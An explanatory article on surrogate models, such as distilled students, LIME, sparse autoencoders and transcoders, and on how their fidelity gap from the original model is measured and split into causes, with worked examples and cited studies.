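# Explaining why a surrogate model behaves differently from the original model

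## What is a surrogate model, and how is its gap from the original measured?

A surrogate model is a model built to reproduce the behaviour of another, already trained model. Call the original f and the surrogate g. An engineer trains f on true answers, such as the spam labels that people gave to thousands of emails. As *Explaining Any ML Model?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2022) explains, the simplest way to get g is to run f on a large set of inputs, record its outputs, and train a simpler model to predict those outputs, right or wrong. Fidelity is how closely g matches f, and the fidelity gap is the remaining difference. Simpler surrogates generally have lower fidelity, so building one involves a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity.

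People accept that trade for different reasons. A company may want a cheaper model because it cannot afford to run the large one for every user. A doctor may want to know which symptoms led a model to predict flu for one patient. A researcher may want to follow the computation inside a language model, which is unreadable in its raw form. The company can accept a gap as long as the cheaper model does its job. The doctor and the researcher use g as evidence about f, so what they learn holds for f only as far as the two agree. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, count surrogates among the common ways of explaining a finished model and warn that such explanations can mislead.

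### Distilled students and LIME

In distillation the original is a "teacher" and the surrogate a smaller "student". A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class, and a function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, train a smaller student model on the large model's class probabilities. They argue that the probabilities of the wrong classes carry information too. A picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The label "car" alone doesn't include this information. Raising the temperature T above its usual value of 1 flattens the distribution, so the small probabilities count for more during training. The inputs used for this training, called the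 transfer set, need no true labels, though Hinton and colleagues found that adding some helps. On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a method for explaining a single prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treat f as a black box that they can query. Suppose f has classified a document as being about atheism. LIME makes many copies of the document with random words deleted, runs f on each copy, and weights each copy by its closeness to the full text. It then fits a linear model g, with one weight per word and at most K words, that minimises

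Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is a copy, z′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which words it kept, and π(z) is its closeness weight. The user sees a handful of words with a positive or negative number beside each. This g describes f around one document, and a word that matters there may be irrelevant elsewhere.

### Surrogates inside a language model

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders imitate parts of a language model, so they need some background. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer adds something to that vector and leaves the earlier contributions in place. The running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, one layer does this:

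x_mid = x + attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It maps the token's vector to a large number of neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits for the next token. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations.

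Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space. Its strength varies from input to input, and ideally it has a meaning that a person can recognise. Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in the small model GPT-2 that responds most to fragments like "owsky", "zyk" and "chenko", which are endings of Polish and other European surnames.

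A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder has the same structure, but it takes the input x of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. The transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues computes feature strengths z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and outputs W_dec z + b_dec. Training minimises the squared distance to the true MLP output plus a penalty on the size of z, which keeps most features at zero. The language model stays frozen, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, while the transcoder trains on up to billions of tokens.

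An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network, while a transcoder can replace a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature found at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base with about 1.18 million features across 36 layers. It uses only 360 of them on any one token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with the output of a CLT and studied the resulting "replacement model" as a stand-in for the original.

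The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of slopes that shows how each output responds to a small change in each input. A surrogate can match a layer's output at an input without matching its Jacobian there. For example, a layer that multiplies two numbers outputs 2 at the input (1, 2), where its slopes are 2 and 1. A surrogate that always outputs 2 matches the layer's output at that input, but its slopes are both zero. If the first number increases to 1.1, the layer outputs 2.2 while the surrogate still outputs 2.

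### Fidelity is not accuracy

Fidelity measures how closely g matches f, while accuracy measures how closely either of them matches the truth. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a surrogate can have high fidelity but much lower accuracy. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the surrogate scored 0.92 against the network. Against the real costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67, which is worse than the 0.78 of an ordinary linear model fitted without the network. The small part of the network's behavior that the surrogate missed contained most of what made the network good at the task.

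High agreement can also be mistaken for successful copying, since two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three separately trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. The middle model therefore looks like a better copy of the strongest, even though neither was distilled from it. To control for this, the paper proposes distilling a second student from a different teacher by the same procedure, then checking whether the first student agrees with its own teacher more than the second student agrees with that same teacher.

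### The measures

*Top-1 agreement* is the share of inputs on which f and g rank the same answer first. If the two models pick the same next token on three out of four prompts, top-1 agreement is 75%. It doesn't measure how the models rank the other answers or how confident either model is.

*KL divergence* takes in the whole distribution. For probabilities p from the original and q from the surrogate,

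KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Say the original gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Top-1 agreement is perfect because both models rank the same token first. The KL divergence, which is zero only for identical distributions, is about 0.085 with the original first and about 0.092 with the surrogate first. Researchers who study fidelity usually put the original first, as *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) does when testing SAEs on a transformer that models the course of patients' diseases.

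*R-squared* suits models that output a number. To calculate it, the sum of the squared differences between f and g is divided by the sum of the squared differences between f and its own average, and the result is subtracted from 1. Suppose a model that scores essays gives four of them 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the surrogate gives 3, 4, 6 and 7. The first sum is 2 and the second is 20, so R-squared is 0.9. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) uses R-squared to measure a surrogate's fidelity to the original and states that a high value does not mean agreement with human graders. If human graders had given these essays 3, 4, 6 and 7, the surrogate would match them exactly, but its fidelity to the original would still be 0.9.

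*Fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) applies the same idea to activations, except that zero is the best score. It divides the squared reconstruction error (the squared distance between the real activation and the reconstructed one) by the variance of the real activations. Suppose an MLP outputs (4, 0) on one token and (0, 4) on another. Their average is (2, 2), and each lies at a squared distance of 8 from it, so the variance is 8. If the transcoder produces (3, 0) and (0, 3), the squared error is 1 on each token, and the FVU is 1/8, or 12.5%. Zhuo and colleagues report an FVU of 27.07% for their CLT, averaged over layers. Such averages can cover a wide range across layers. In a version with the same number of active features at every layer, FVU was 5–12% in the first few layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19.

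In some models, nearly all the activation variance lies along one direction, so an SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately gets a low FVU, however poorly it reconstructs the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a dictionary that explains 99.96% of the variance overall but misses 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

*Replacement error* measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's final output. Dunefsky and colleagues measure the original's average loss on next-token prediction, swap one MLP for its transcoder, measure again and subtract. The loss on a token is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss rises from 0.693 to 0.916, a replacement error of 0.223. But if it rises from 0.4 to 0.5 on another token, the two changes in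 loss average to zero, even though the swap altered both predictions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, prevent some of this cancellation by taking the absolute difference for each stretch of text before averaging. KL divergence on the final outputs avoids the problem altogether, because it doesn't depend on which token was correct.

Some authors rescale the change in loss by comparing it with the increase caused by replacing the activation with zeros. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes one such measure, the "fraction of loss recovered". If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 8.0 with zeros and 3.5 with the SAE, the SAE recovers 90%. The 0.5 rise in loss still means that the model gives the right token about 39% less probability, as a geometric average. Replacing an activation with zeros is a very easy baseline to beat, so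 I would put little weight on a percentage reported without the raw losses.

### Which inputs, and which measure

Each of these numbers holds only for a particular set of inputs, and the choice of inputs can matter as much as the surrogate. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest CLT for the 18-layer model matches the original's top token 50% of the time. They measured this on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out "boring" tokens, so the figure applies to fairly hard cases and is a poor guide to ordinary text. Zhuo and colleagues exclude tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of which are the first token of a sequence, from both training and testing. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests on text from the same distribution as its training text, a common practice that leaves other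 kinds of text untested. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, on California house prices, a linear surrogate had an R-squared of about 0.65 against the network on middle-income data and 0.289 on the lowest-income tenth.

No amount of testing removes this dependence when f is a black box. Renftle and colleagues observe that one input on which two models differ proves that they are different, but agreement on every input tried so far does not show that they will agree on the next.

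The choice of measure can reverse a comparison, so a developer who picks the test partly determines which explanation appears more faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines explanations that score the parts of an input by importance, as LIME does, and finds that accepted tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

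### Four candidate causes

Researchers tend to attribute disagreement between g and f to one of four causes. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal combine a version of all four in one formula, though they use it to bound the original model's error on its task.

Reconstruction error is the most direct source of the gap. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) or transcoder passes on a slightly wrong vector, and the later layers compute from it. How much harm this does depends on those layers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that Llama-3-8B amplifies an error less when it is introduced late than when it is introduced early.

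Distribution mismatch means that g receives inputs unlike those it was fitted or tested on. This can happen even when the text is unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLT on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model the later layers receive activations distorted by earlier reconstructions. One cause of the gap can therefore produce another, so the four causes can't safely be treated as separate parts of it.

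Model complexity causes a gap when no surrogate of the chosen kind can approximate f closely. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains images by switching patches on and off, and no combination of patches can represent an overall tint, so more samples would not help.

Task risk is the expected error against the true labels or the actual next token. Unlike the other measures, which compare f and g, it is calculated for each model separately. Two models can have the same task risk and make their mistakes on entirely different inputs.

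## How can the gap be split, and when do the parts add up?

Researchers split the gap between a surrogate and the original model by cause so that a developer knows which cause to work on first. They do this in one of three ways. An exact split writes the gap as a sum of terms. A bounding split gives terms whose sum is at least as large as the gap. An interventional split measures how much the gap changes when one cause is removed. Each method assigns a number to each cause, but the numbers mean different things and can differ greatly for the same surrogate.

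### Exact sums

The classical exact split comes from Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. They wrote it for ordinary prediction, and it carries over to surrogates with little change. Let R(g) be the average discrepancy between a surrogate g and the original f over some distribution of inputs. The split compares three surrogates:

- g* is the best surrogate in the chosen class, such as the best of all linear models.
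- gₙ is the member of that class with the smallest discrepancy on the n inputs sampled for training.
- g̃ is the surrogate that training actually returns, which may fall short of gₙ.

The gap is then

R(g̃) = R(g*) + [R(gₙ) − R(g*)] + [R(g̃) − R(gₙ)]

These terms are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. Suppose the best linear surrogate has a gap of 0.10, the one that best fits the sample has a gap of 0.13, and training stops at one with a gap of 0.14. The three errors are then 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01. Bottou and Bousquet average each term over random training sets and measure error relative to the best possible predictor. For a surrogate, that predictor is f itself, whose gap is zero, so the three terms add up to the whole gap.

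The remedies for the three terms are a larger class of models, more samples and more thorough training, but they interfere with each other. A larger class lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, because the same samples are used to choose among more candidates. Larger classes and larger samples also take longer to train. Bottou and Bousquet therefore distinguish problems that are short of data from problems that are short of computing time. When time is limited, stopping each optimisation early can improve the result, because it leaves time to train on more examples. Many surrogates are in this position, since f can label as many inputs as the developer has the resources to run. The optimisation error can even be negative, because gₙ is the best fit to the training sample and a less thorough fit sometimes does better on new inputs.

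The terms add up because the intermediate quantities cancel, which happens for any chain of reference models, so a correct total isn't evidence that the split has found the right causes. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) builds such a chain for AI agents that store and later retrieve information. The researchers measure the agent's accuracy, replace its retrieval with a perfect version, and then replace its stored notes as well. If accuracy goes from 50% to 60% to 90%, they count 10 points as retrieval error, 30 as storage error and the last 10 as failure to use the evidence the agent was given. The parts always sum to the total error, but the paper describes the result as a pointer to a likely stage and "not as an exact causal decomposition".

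Bottou and Bousquet assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so none of their terms covers distribution mismatch. A small example can include it. Let f(x) = x², and let the surrogate be a straight line. For inputs spread evenly over [0, 1], the best line is g(x) = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 0.0056. Now someone uses g on [1, 2]. At x = 2 the original gives 4 and the surrogate gives 1.83, and the mean squared error over the interval is 1.3389. The best line for [1, 2] would have been h(x) = 3x − 13/6, again with an error of 0.0056. So

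1.3389 = 0.0056 + 1.3333

where 0.0056 is the error that no line can avoid and 1.3333 is the cost of fitting on the wrong interval. On this accounting, distribution mismatch causes 99.6% of the gap and model complexity almost none of it.

### Upper bounds

A bounding split usually rests on the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. For any intermediate model h,

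d(f, g) ≤ d(f, h) + d(h, g)

The inequality holds for distances, so the example must use the square root of each mean squared error. The distance from x² to the old line is 1.157. The distance from x² to the best line for [1, 2] is about 0.075, and the distance from that line to the old one is about 1.155. These two add up to about 1.23, so the bound is only 6% too high.

A bound that adds the sizes of the errors can be much larger than the gap when the errors cancel. Suppose the original outputs 10, an intermediate model outputs 13 and the surrogate outputs 11. The gap is 1, but the bound is 3 + 2 = 5. If a developer makes the surrogate match the intermediate model, the second term becomes zero and the bound falls from 5 to 3, but the gap rises from 1 to 3. A developer who ranks repairs by the terms of a bound can therefore make the surrogate worse.

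Bounds are more useful where nobody can measure the gap directly. *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (Reeb, Patel and colleagues, 2022) considers products such as driver-assistance systems, for which engineers have a simulation of the whole but real measurements only of the separate components. For each component in turn, the method searches for the output distribution furthest from the simulated one that still respects the limits already set for the component's inputs. This gives an upper limit on the real system's failure rate that covers both inaccurate simulations and shifted inputs. In practice the limit is an estimate rather than a strict bound, because the search uses only mixtures of measured cases. A pessimistic limit suits safety engineers, for whom wrongly approving a system is far worse than wrongly rejecting it. It is less helpful for choosing a repair,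 since the worst cases of different components may never occur together.

Bottou and Bousquet also use bounds to compare training algorithms. For a linear model with d parameters, trained on n examples to within a tolerance ρ of the best fit, they bound the sum of the estimation and optimisation errors by c(ρ + √(d/n)). Quadrupling the number of examples halves the √(d/n) term. But c is an unspecified constant, so the formula gives a rate of improvement but not the size of either error. They note that even this rate is too pessimistic in many important cases.

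A bound also fails if someone underestimates one of its terms. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that this can make a bound for shifted inputs look tight when it is false. The same could happen to Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's four-cause bound.

### Removing one cause at a time

An interventional split replaces the accounting with an experiment. In the x² example a developer could repair the distribution by refitting on [1, 2], or repair the complexity by allowing quadratics. The mean squared error on [1, 2] is then:

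| Surrogate | Fitted on [0, 1] | Fitted on [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Best line | 1.3389 | 0.0056 |
| Best quadratic | 0 | 0 |

Since x² is a quadratic, a quadratic fitted on [0, 1] matches it everywhere. Allowing quadratics therefore removes the entire gap without any change to the data, although the exact sum attributed only 0.0056 to complexity. If the developer refits first, the distribution repair removes 1.3333 and the complexity repair removes the remaining 0.0056. In the opposite order, the complexity repair removes all 1.3389. Nearly all of the gap can therefore be attributed to either cause, depending on which one the developer repairs first.

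In *TIDE*, Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in the COCO toolkit, which is widely used to evaluate object detectors. The toolkit corrects one type of error at a time, keeping earlier corrections in place, and records how much each correction raises the detector's score. Background errors, where the detector reports an object that isn't there, came second to last and looked especially important. When Bolya and colleagues corrected background errors before classification errors, background errors appeared to contribute drastically less and every other type appeared to contribute more.

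The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose a detector makes 50 correct detections and two batches of 50 false ones. Its precision, the share of detections that are correct, is 33%. Removing one batch raises it to 50%, and then removing the other raises it to 100%. The batches are the same size, but the one removed second appears three times as harmful because removing it adds 50 percentage points instead of 17.

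Bolya and colleagues instead measure every correction separately, starting from the unrepaired detector. They argue that developers never eliminate one type of error completely before starting on the next, so a gain that assumes they have is of little use. Measured this way, the parts no longer add up to the gap. In the x² example, the separate gains are 1.3333 and 1.3389, which add up to almost twice the gap. This seems a good trade for a developer, because each number correctly predicts what one available repair would achieve.

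The gains from repairing components separately can also add up to less than the gain from repairing them together, and a separate repair can do harm. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied an image captioning system with three components. The first lists words for the objects and activities in the image, the second writes candidate captions, and the third picks the best one. Crowd workers corrected each component's output by hand, and the researchers then ran the rest of the system as usual. The share of satisfactory captions rose from 57.8% to 68.0% with a corrected word list, to 59.3% with corrected candidates and to 73.6% with a corrected final choice. With all three corrections it reached 86.9%, a gain slightly larger than the sum of the separate gains. The system's designers had expected the word list to matter more than the final choice.

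Correcting only the activities in the word list lowered the share slightly, to 57.1%, because the system often could not build a sensible sentence around the correct activity. In one case, workers removed a wrongly detected computer from the words for a picture of a teddy bear in glasses. This made the caption worse because the language component gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person.

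Researchers can measure such dependence by testing two repairs separately and together. Xu, Li and Ma (2026), in *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?*, asked three vision-language models to find two characters among 16 images and translate their colours and head shapes into code names, using a codebook that was itself one of the images. Supplying a written description of the characters raised accuracy by 54.6 percentage points, while supplying the codebook as text lowered it by 6.0 points. Supplying both raised it by 57.4 points, so the codebook text added 2.8 points when the description was present. The interaction, meaning the joint effect minus the two separate effects, was 57.4 − 54.6 + 6.0 = 8.8 points. The codebook text alone lowered accuracy mostly because it led models to leave out the required "Final answer" line. Without that formatting rule, it raised accuracy by only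 0.5 points.

A positive interaction means that the two repairs together close more of the gap than the sum of what each closes alone, and a negative one means that their effects overlap. In the x² example the interaction is −1.3333, because either repair alone closes almost all of the gap that the other would close.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, removes the dependence on order by averaging over all orders. Let v be the amount of the gap that a set of repairs removes. For distribution D and complexity C, the share of D is

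½ [v(D) − v(no repair)] + ½ [v(D and C) − v(C)]

which is ½ × 1.3333 + ½ × 0, or 0.667. Complexity receives ½ × 1.3389 + ½ × 0.0056, or 0.672. The shares add up to 1.3389 and don't depend on an arbitrary choice of order. But refitting removes 1.333 and allowing quadratics removes 1.339, so neither share predicts the effect of the repair it is named after. The calculation is also expensive. Four causes require measurements for 16 combinations of repairs, and each further cause doubles the number.

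Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply the Shapley value to changes in a model's performance between two environments. They show that the Shapley value cannot replace causal knowledge. Suppose a model predicts Y from X, and the averages of both rise. The rise in Y may have caused the rise in X, or the reverse. In their example, the model's error changes by the same amount in both cases, but the correct attribution differs. Their method therefore requires the user to specify in advance which variables influence which.

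An experimenter can also modify the original model and measure how the gap changes. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) studies explanations that mark the pixels an image classifier responds to most strongly. These maps look grainy, so many tools compute them for a smoothed surrogate of the classifier. To find the source of the graininess, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks that differed only in the smoothness of their activation function. Sharper functions gave grainier maps on all three image datasets they used. A grainier map needs more smoothing, which widens the gap between the surrogate's explanation and the original's. This is good evidence that complexity is a cause of the gap, but it doesn't help someone fix the gap for an existing classifier. The measure also compares only average graininess, so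 it can miss a difference between two equally grainy maps that highlight different pixels.

A successful repair doesn't necessarily identify a unique cause. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) defines the effect of an intervention as the average error without it minus the average error with it, and notes that a positive effect shows only that the system is sensitive to that intervention. In the x² example, either of two repairs removes nearly all of the gap, so neither repair identifies the only cause.

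### What a small gap can hide

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) begins with the earlier choice of what the surrogate should reproduce. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain activity that seemed to track human emotions. They had deliberately used a standard analysis that ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any method that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

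It treats every explanation as a surrogate built for a task, and a task has three parts: a distribution of queries about the original, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of discrepancy between answers. A query can be an ordinary input or an intervention, such as "What would the network output if this activation were 3?" For LIME, the queries are the copies of a text with words deleted, the class is the linear models with at most K words, and the discrepancy is the squared difference. The risk of an explanation e is

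L(e) = average over queries q of D(original's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The residual risk is the lowest value of L that any admissible explanation can reach. It corresponds to the approximation error, except that the queries can include interventions.

The paper distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail:

- Estimation error: the explanation changes with the random seed, the dataset or the settings.
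- Misspecification: the residual risk is high, so even the best admissible explanation fits poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Claim mismatch: the researcher measures one thing and claims another, for example by showing that a concept can be read from a network's activations and concluding that the network computes it.

Estimation error and misspecification make the gap larger. Non-identifiability and claim mismatch can occur even when the gap is zero, so splitting the gap cannot reveal them.

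A tiny network from the paper shows how this happens. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. One explanation keeps only A, another keeps only B, and both reproduce the output perfectly. They can fail once we add queries that force one node to a value. With A forced to 1, the network always outputs 1, but the explanation that keeps only B still outputs X, so it is wrong whenever X is 0. If X is equally often 0 and 1, and the ordinary query and the four possible interventions count equally, this explanation's gap rises from 0 to 0.2. Only the explanation with both nodes keeps a gap of zero. Removing queries never helps single out one explanation, because any explanation that answers the full set correctly also answers the remaining queries correctly.

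### Tests on randomised networks

The paper proposes detecting dead salmons by running the same method on copies of the network with random weights. If b of B random copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1). With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. Much of this information is already in the words, and it survives a pass through random layers. In a third experiment, the researchers kept the trained word representations of a small model and randomised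 the layers above them. The initial representations predicted the location of places with an R-squared of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so in this case training had added something.

SAEs face the same difficulty. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In many settings, the two versions had similar scores for reconstruction and for how well another language model could describe the features. One measure did separate trained models from randomised ones. Features in the trained models' later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while most features in the randomised models stayed tied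 to one or a few. The two versions were also easier to tell apart in small models than in large ones. Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly, since such a network still preserves structure from its input. The similar scores therefore make a good score weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, but they don't prove that the SAEs are wrong about either network.

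Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the surrogate instead, freezing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest. The partly random SAE had an explained variance (1 minus the FVU) of 0.79, against 0.85 for a fully trained SAE. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour. The paper also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error may therefore not recover more of the features that produced the activations.

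*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls randomised controls a low bar and answers several objections to its wider programme. One objection is that better methods will fix these problems without new statistics, but the paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical. Another is that a network implements one particular algorithm and researchers should just look for it. They would still need evidence that singles out that algorithm, which is the identifiability problem again. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help, because in the two-node network A alone and B alone are equally simple. This example makes the last two replies convincing.

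Some researchers prefer to treat explanations as descriptive statistics, without causal claims. The paper accepts this for ordinary inputs but not for claims that a component performs a certain step, which require interventions. Pragmatists judge an explanation by its usefulness, but the paper replies that spurious explanations ("dead salmons") can also score well on a benchmark that lacks a control. This reply is less persuasive for a company that only needs a cheap student model to do a job well. The paper also concedes that its framework lets researchers choose the task on which their favourite explanation performs best, as long as they disclose the choice. The framework exempts exploratory work.

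### The repair test

A term in a split is informative to a developer if a change aimed at it lowers the total gap by about the amount predicted from the term. To apply this repair test, the developer measures the gap, writes down the predicted reduction, makes the change and measures the gap again.

The mismatch term in the x² example passes the test: refitting the line on [1, 2] reduces the gap by 1.3333, exactly as predicted. The complexity term predicts a reduction of 0.0056, but allowing quadratics removes 1.3389, which is 241 times as much. That prediction is correct only after the line has been refitted. Terms that add up exactly to the gap can therefore include one that is badly wrong about the current surrogate, so the test has to apply each change to that surrogate.

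Real repairs are rarely complete, so the prediction should allow for partial ones. If the developer moves the line only halfway towards the best line for [1, 2], the mean squared error falls by 1.0, which is three quarters of the mismatch term, because halving a distance divides its square by four. A repair can also fail because of side effects. The codebook text of Xu and colleagues would have failed the test largely because of a missing answer line, so a failed repair is a reason to check what else the change affected before dismissing the term. The inputs and the measure must stay the same throughout, or a switch to easier inputs could be mistaken for a repair.

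## Why does a distilled student differ from its teacher?

Distillation trains a student to minimise a measure of the gap between it and its teacher, yet a large gap often remains. The student may be too small to match the teacher (approximation error), the transfer set may not show how the teacher behaves on other inputs (estimation error), or training may fail to find a match that exists (optimisation error). Students that generate text are also affected by distribution mismatch, a difference between the text they are trained on and the text they generate.

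### The distillation loss

The teacher's class probabilities for each input serve as "soft labels" for the student. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are 5, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the soft labels are about 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 4 they are about 57%, 27% and 16%. The student's logits go through softmax at the same temperature T, and the loss for that input is

L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

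where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. Training changes the student's weights to lower the average loss over the transfer set. High temperatures make the updates smaller, and the factor T² compensates for this.

At T = 1, the loss equals KL(p‖q) plus the entropy of p, which depends only on the teacher. In the example, the entropy is 0.23, so even a perfect copy would have a loss of 0.23. A developer has to subtract this entropy from the loss to measure the gap between student and teacher.

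The temperature also affects which part of the teacher's behaviour the student copies. At very high temperatures, the loss behaves like the squared difference between the two sets of logits, and every class counts equally. Stanton and colleagues suggest a moderate value such as 4 for a much smaller student, so that it uses its limited capacity to match the teacher's top-ranked classes. In their main experiments, they train students on the teacher's outputs alone, so a conflict between the true labels and the teacher can't explain the gaps they found between student and teacher.

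### A student with the teacher's architecture

"Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?" (2021) uses self-distillation, in which the student has the same architecture as the teacher. The student could match the teacher exactly by having the same weights, so any difference between them must come from the data or the training.

In an easy first task, the teacher was a small digit-recognition network trained on only 200 images. A student with the same architecture learned from the teacher's outputs on up to several hundred thousand images of handwritten characters. The two networks agreed on more than 99% of test images.

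The result was very different for ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Stanton and colleagues enlarged the transfer set with pictures from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces new images resembling those it was trained on. As they added pictures, the student agreed with its teacher on more test images, but agreement stayed below 80%. Meanwhile, the student's test accuracy fell, and it lost the advantage it had held over its teacher with a small transfer set. When the teacher was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of three networks, extra pictures raised agreement and slightly raised accuracy too. An ensemble is more accurate than a single network, so a student has more to gain from copying it.

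Doubling the depth of a single student, to test whether it was too small to copy an ensemble, raised agreement by only 2 to 3 percentage points. Ensembles with more members were also easier to copy than those with fewer, which is hard to explain by a lack of capacity.

Changing the transfer data also helped little. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best image augmentation gave 86% agreement between student and teacher, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature. In another experiment, the teachers trained on half of the images, and different students learned from that half, the other half or both. Students that learned only from the half the teacher had not seen matched the teacher more closely but were less accurate than those that learned only from the teacher's half. Students that learned from both halves did best, but agreement never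 rose much above 85%.

Stanton and colleagues then checked whether students matched their teachers on the transfer set. With 50,000 GAN-generated images, the ResNet-56 student agreed with its teacher on 95% of the transfer set. With a combination of rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, agreement fell to 60%. Yet this combination led to better agreement on test images than some milder alterations, even though those had produced closer matches in training. More varied data makes it harder for a student to match its teacher in training, but the match carries over better to new images.

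An experiment with a smaller network, ResNet-20, isolated the training problem. The student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the transfer set after 300 passes through the data and on 83.3% after 5,000. Switching to Adam, another common training algorithm, lowered agreement. Other students started from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights in the mixture, training settled on a poor match. With 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Starting a student from the weights the teacher had *before* its own training didn't help, and agreement on test images stayed at about 77%. A near-perfect match was therefore possible, but ordinary training from a random start did not reach it.

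A single agreement score on test images does not show why a student differs from its teacher. Suppose two students each agree with their teachers on 80% of test images. If the first agrees on 100% of its transfer set, the data did not determine the teacher's behaviour on new images. If the second agrees on only 80% of its transfer set, either it is too small or its training failed. Self-distillation rules out the possibility that the student is too small, because the student has the same architecture as the teacher.

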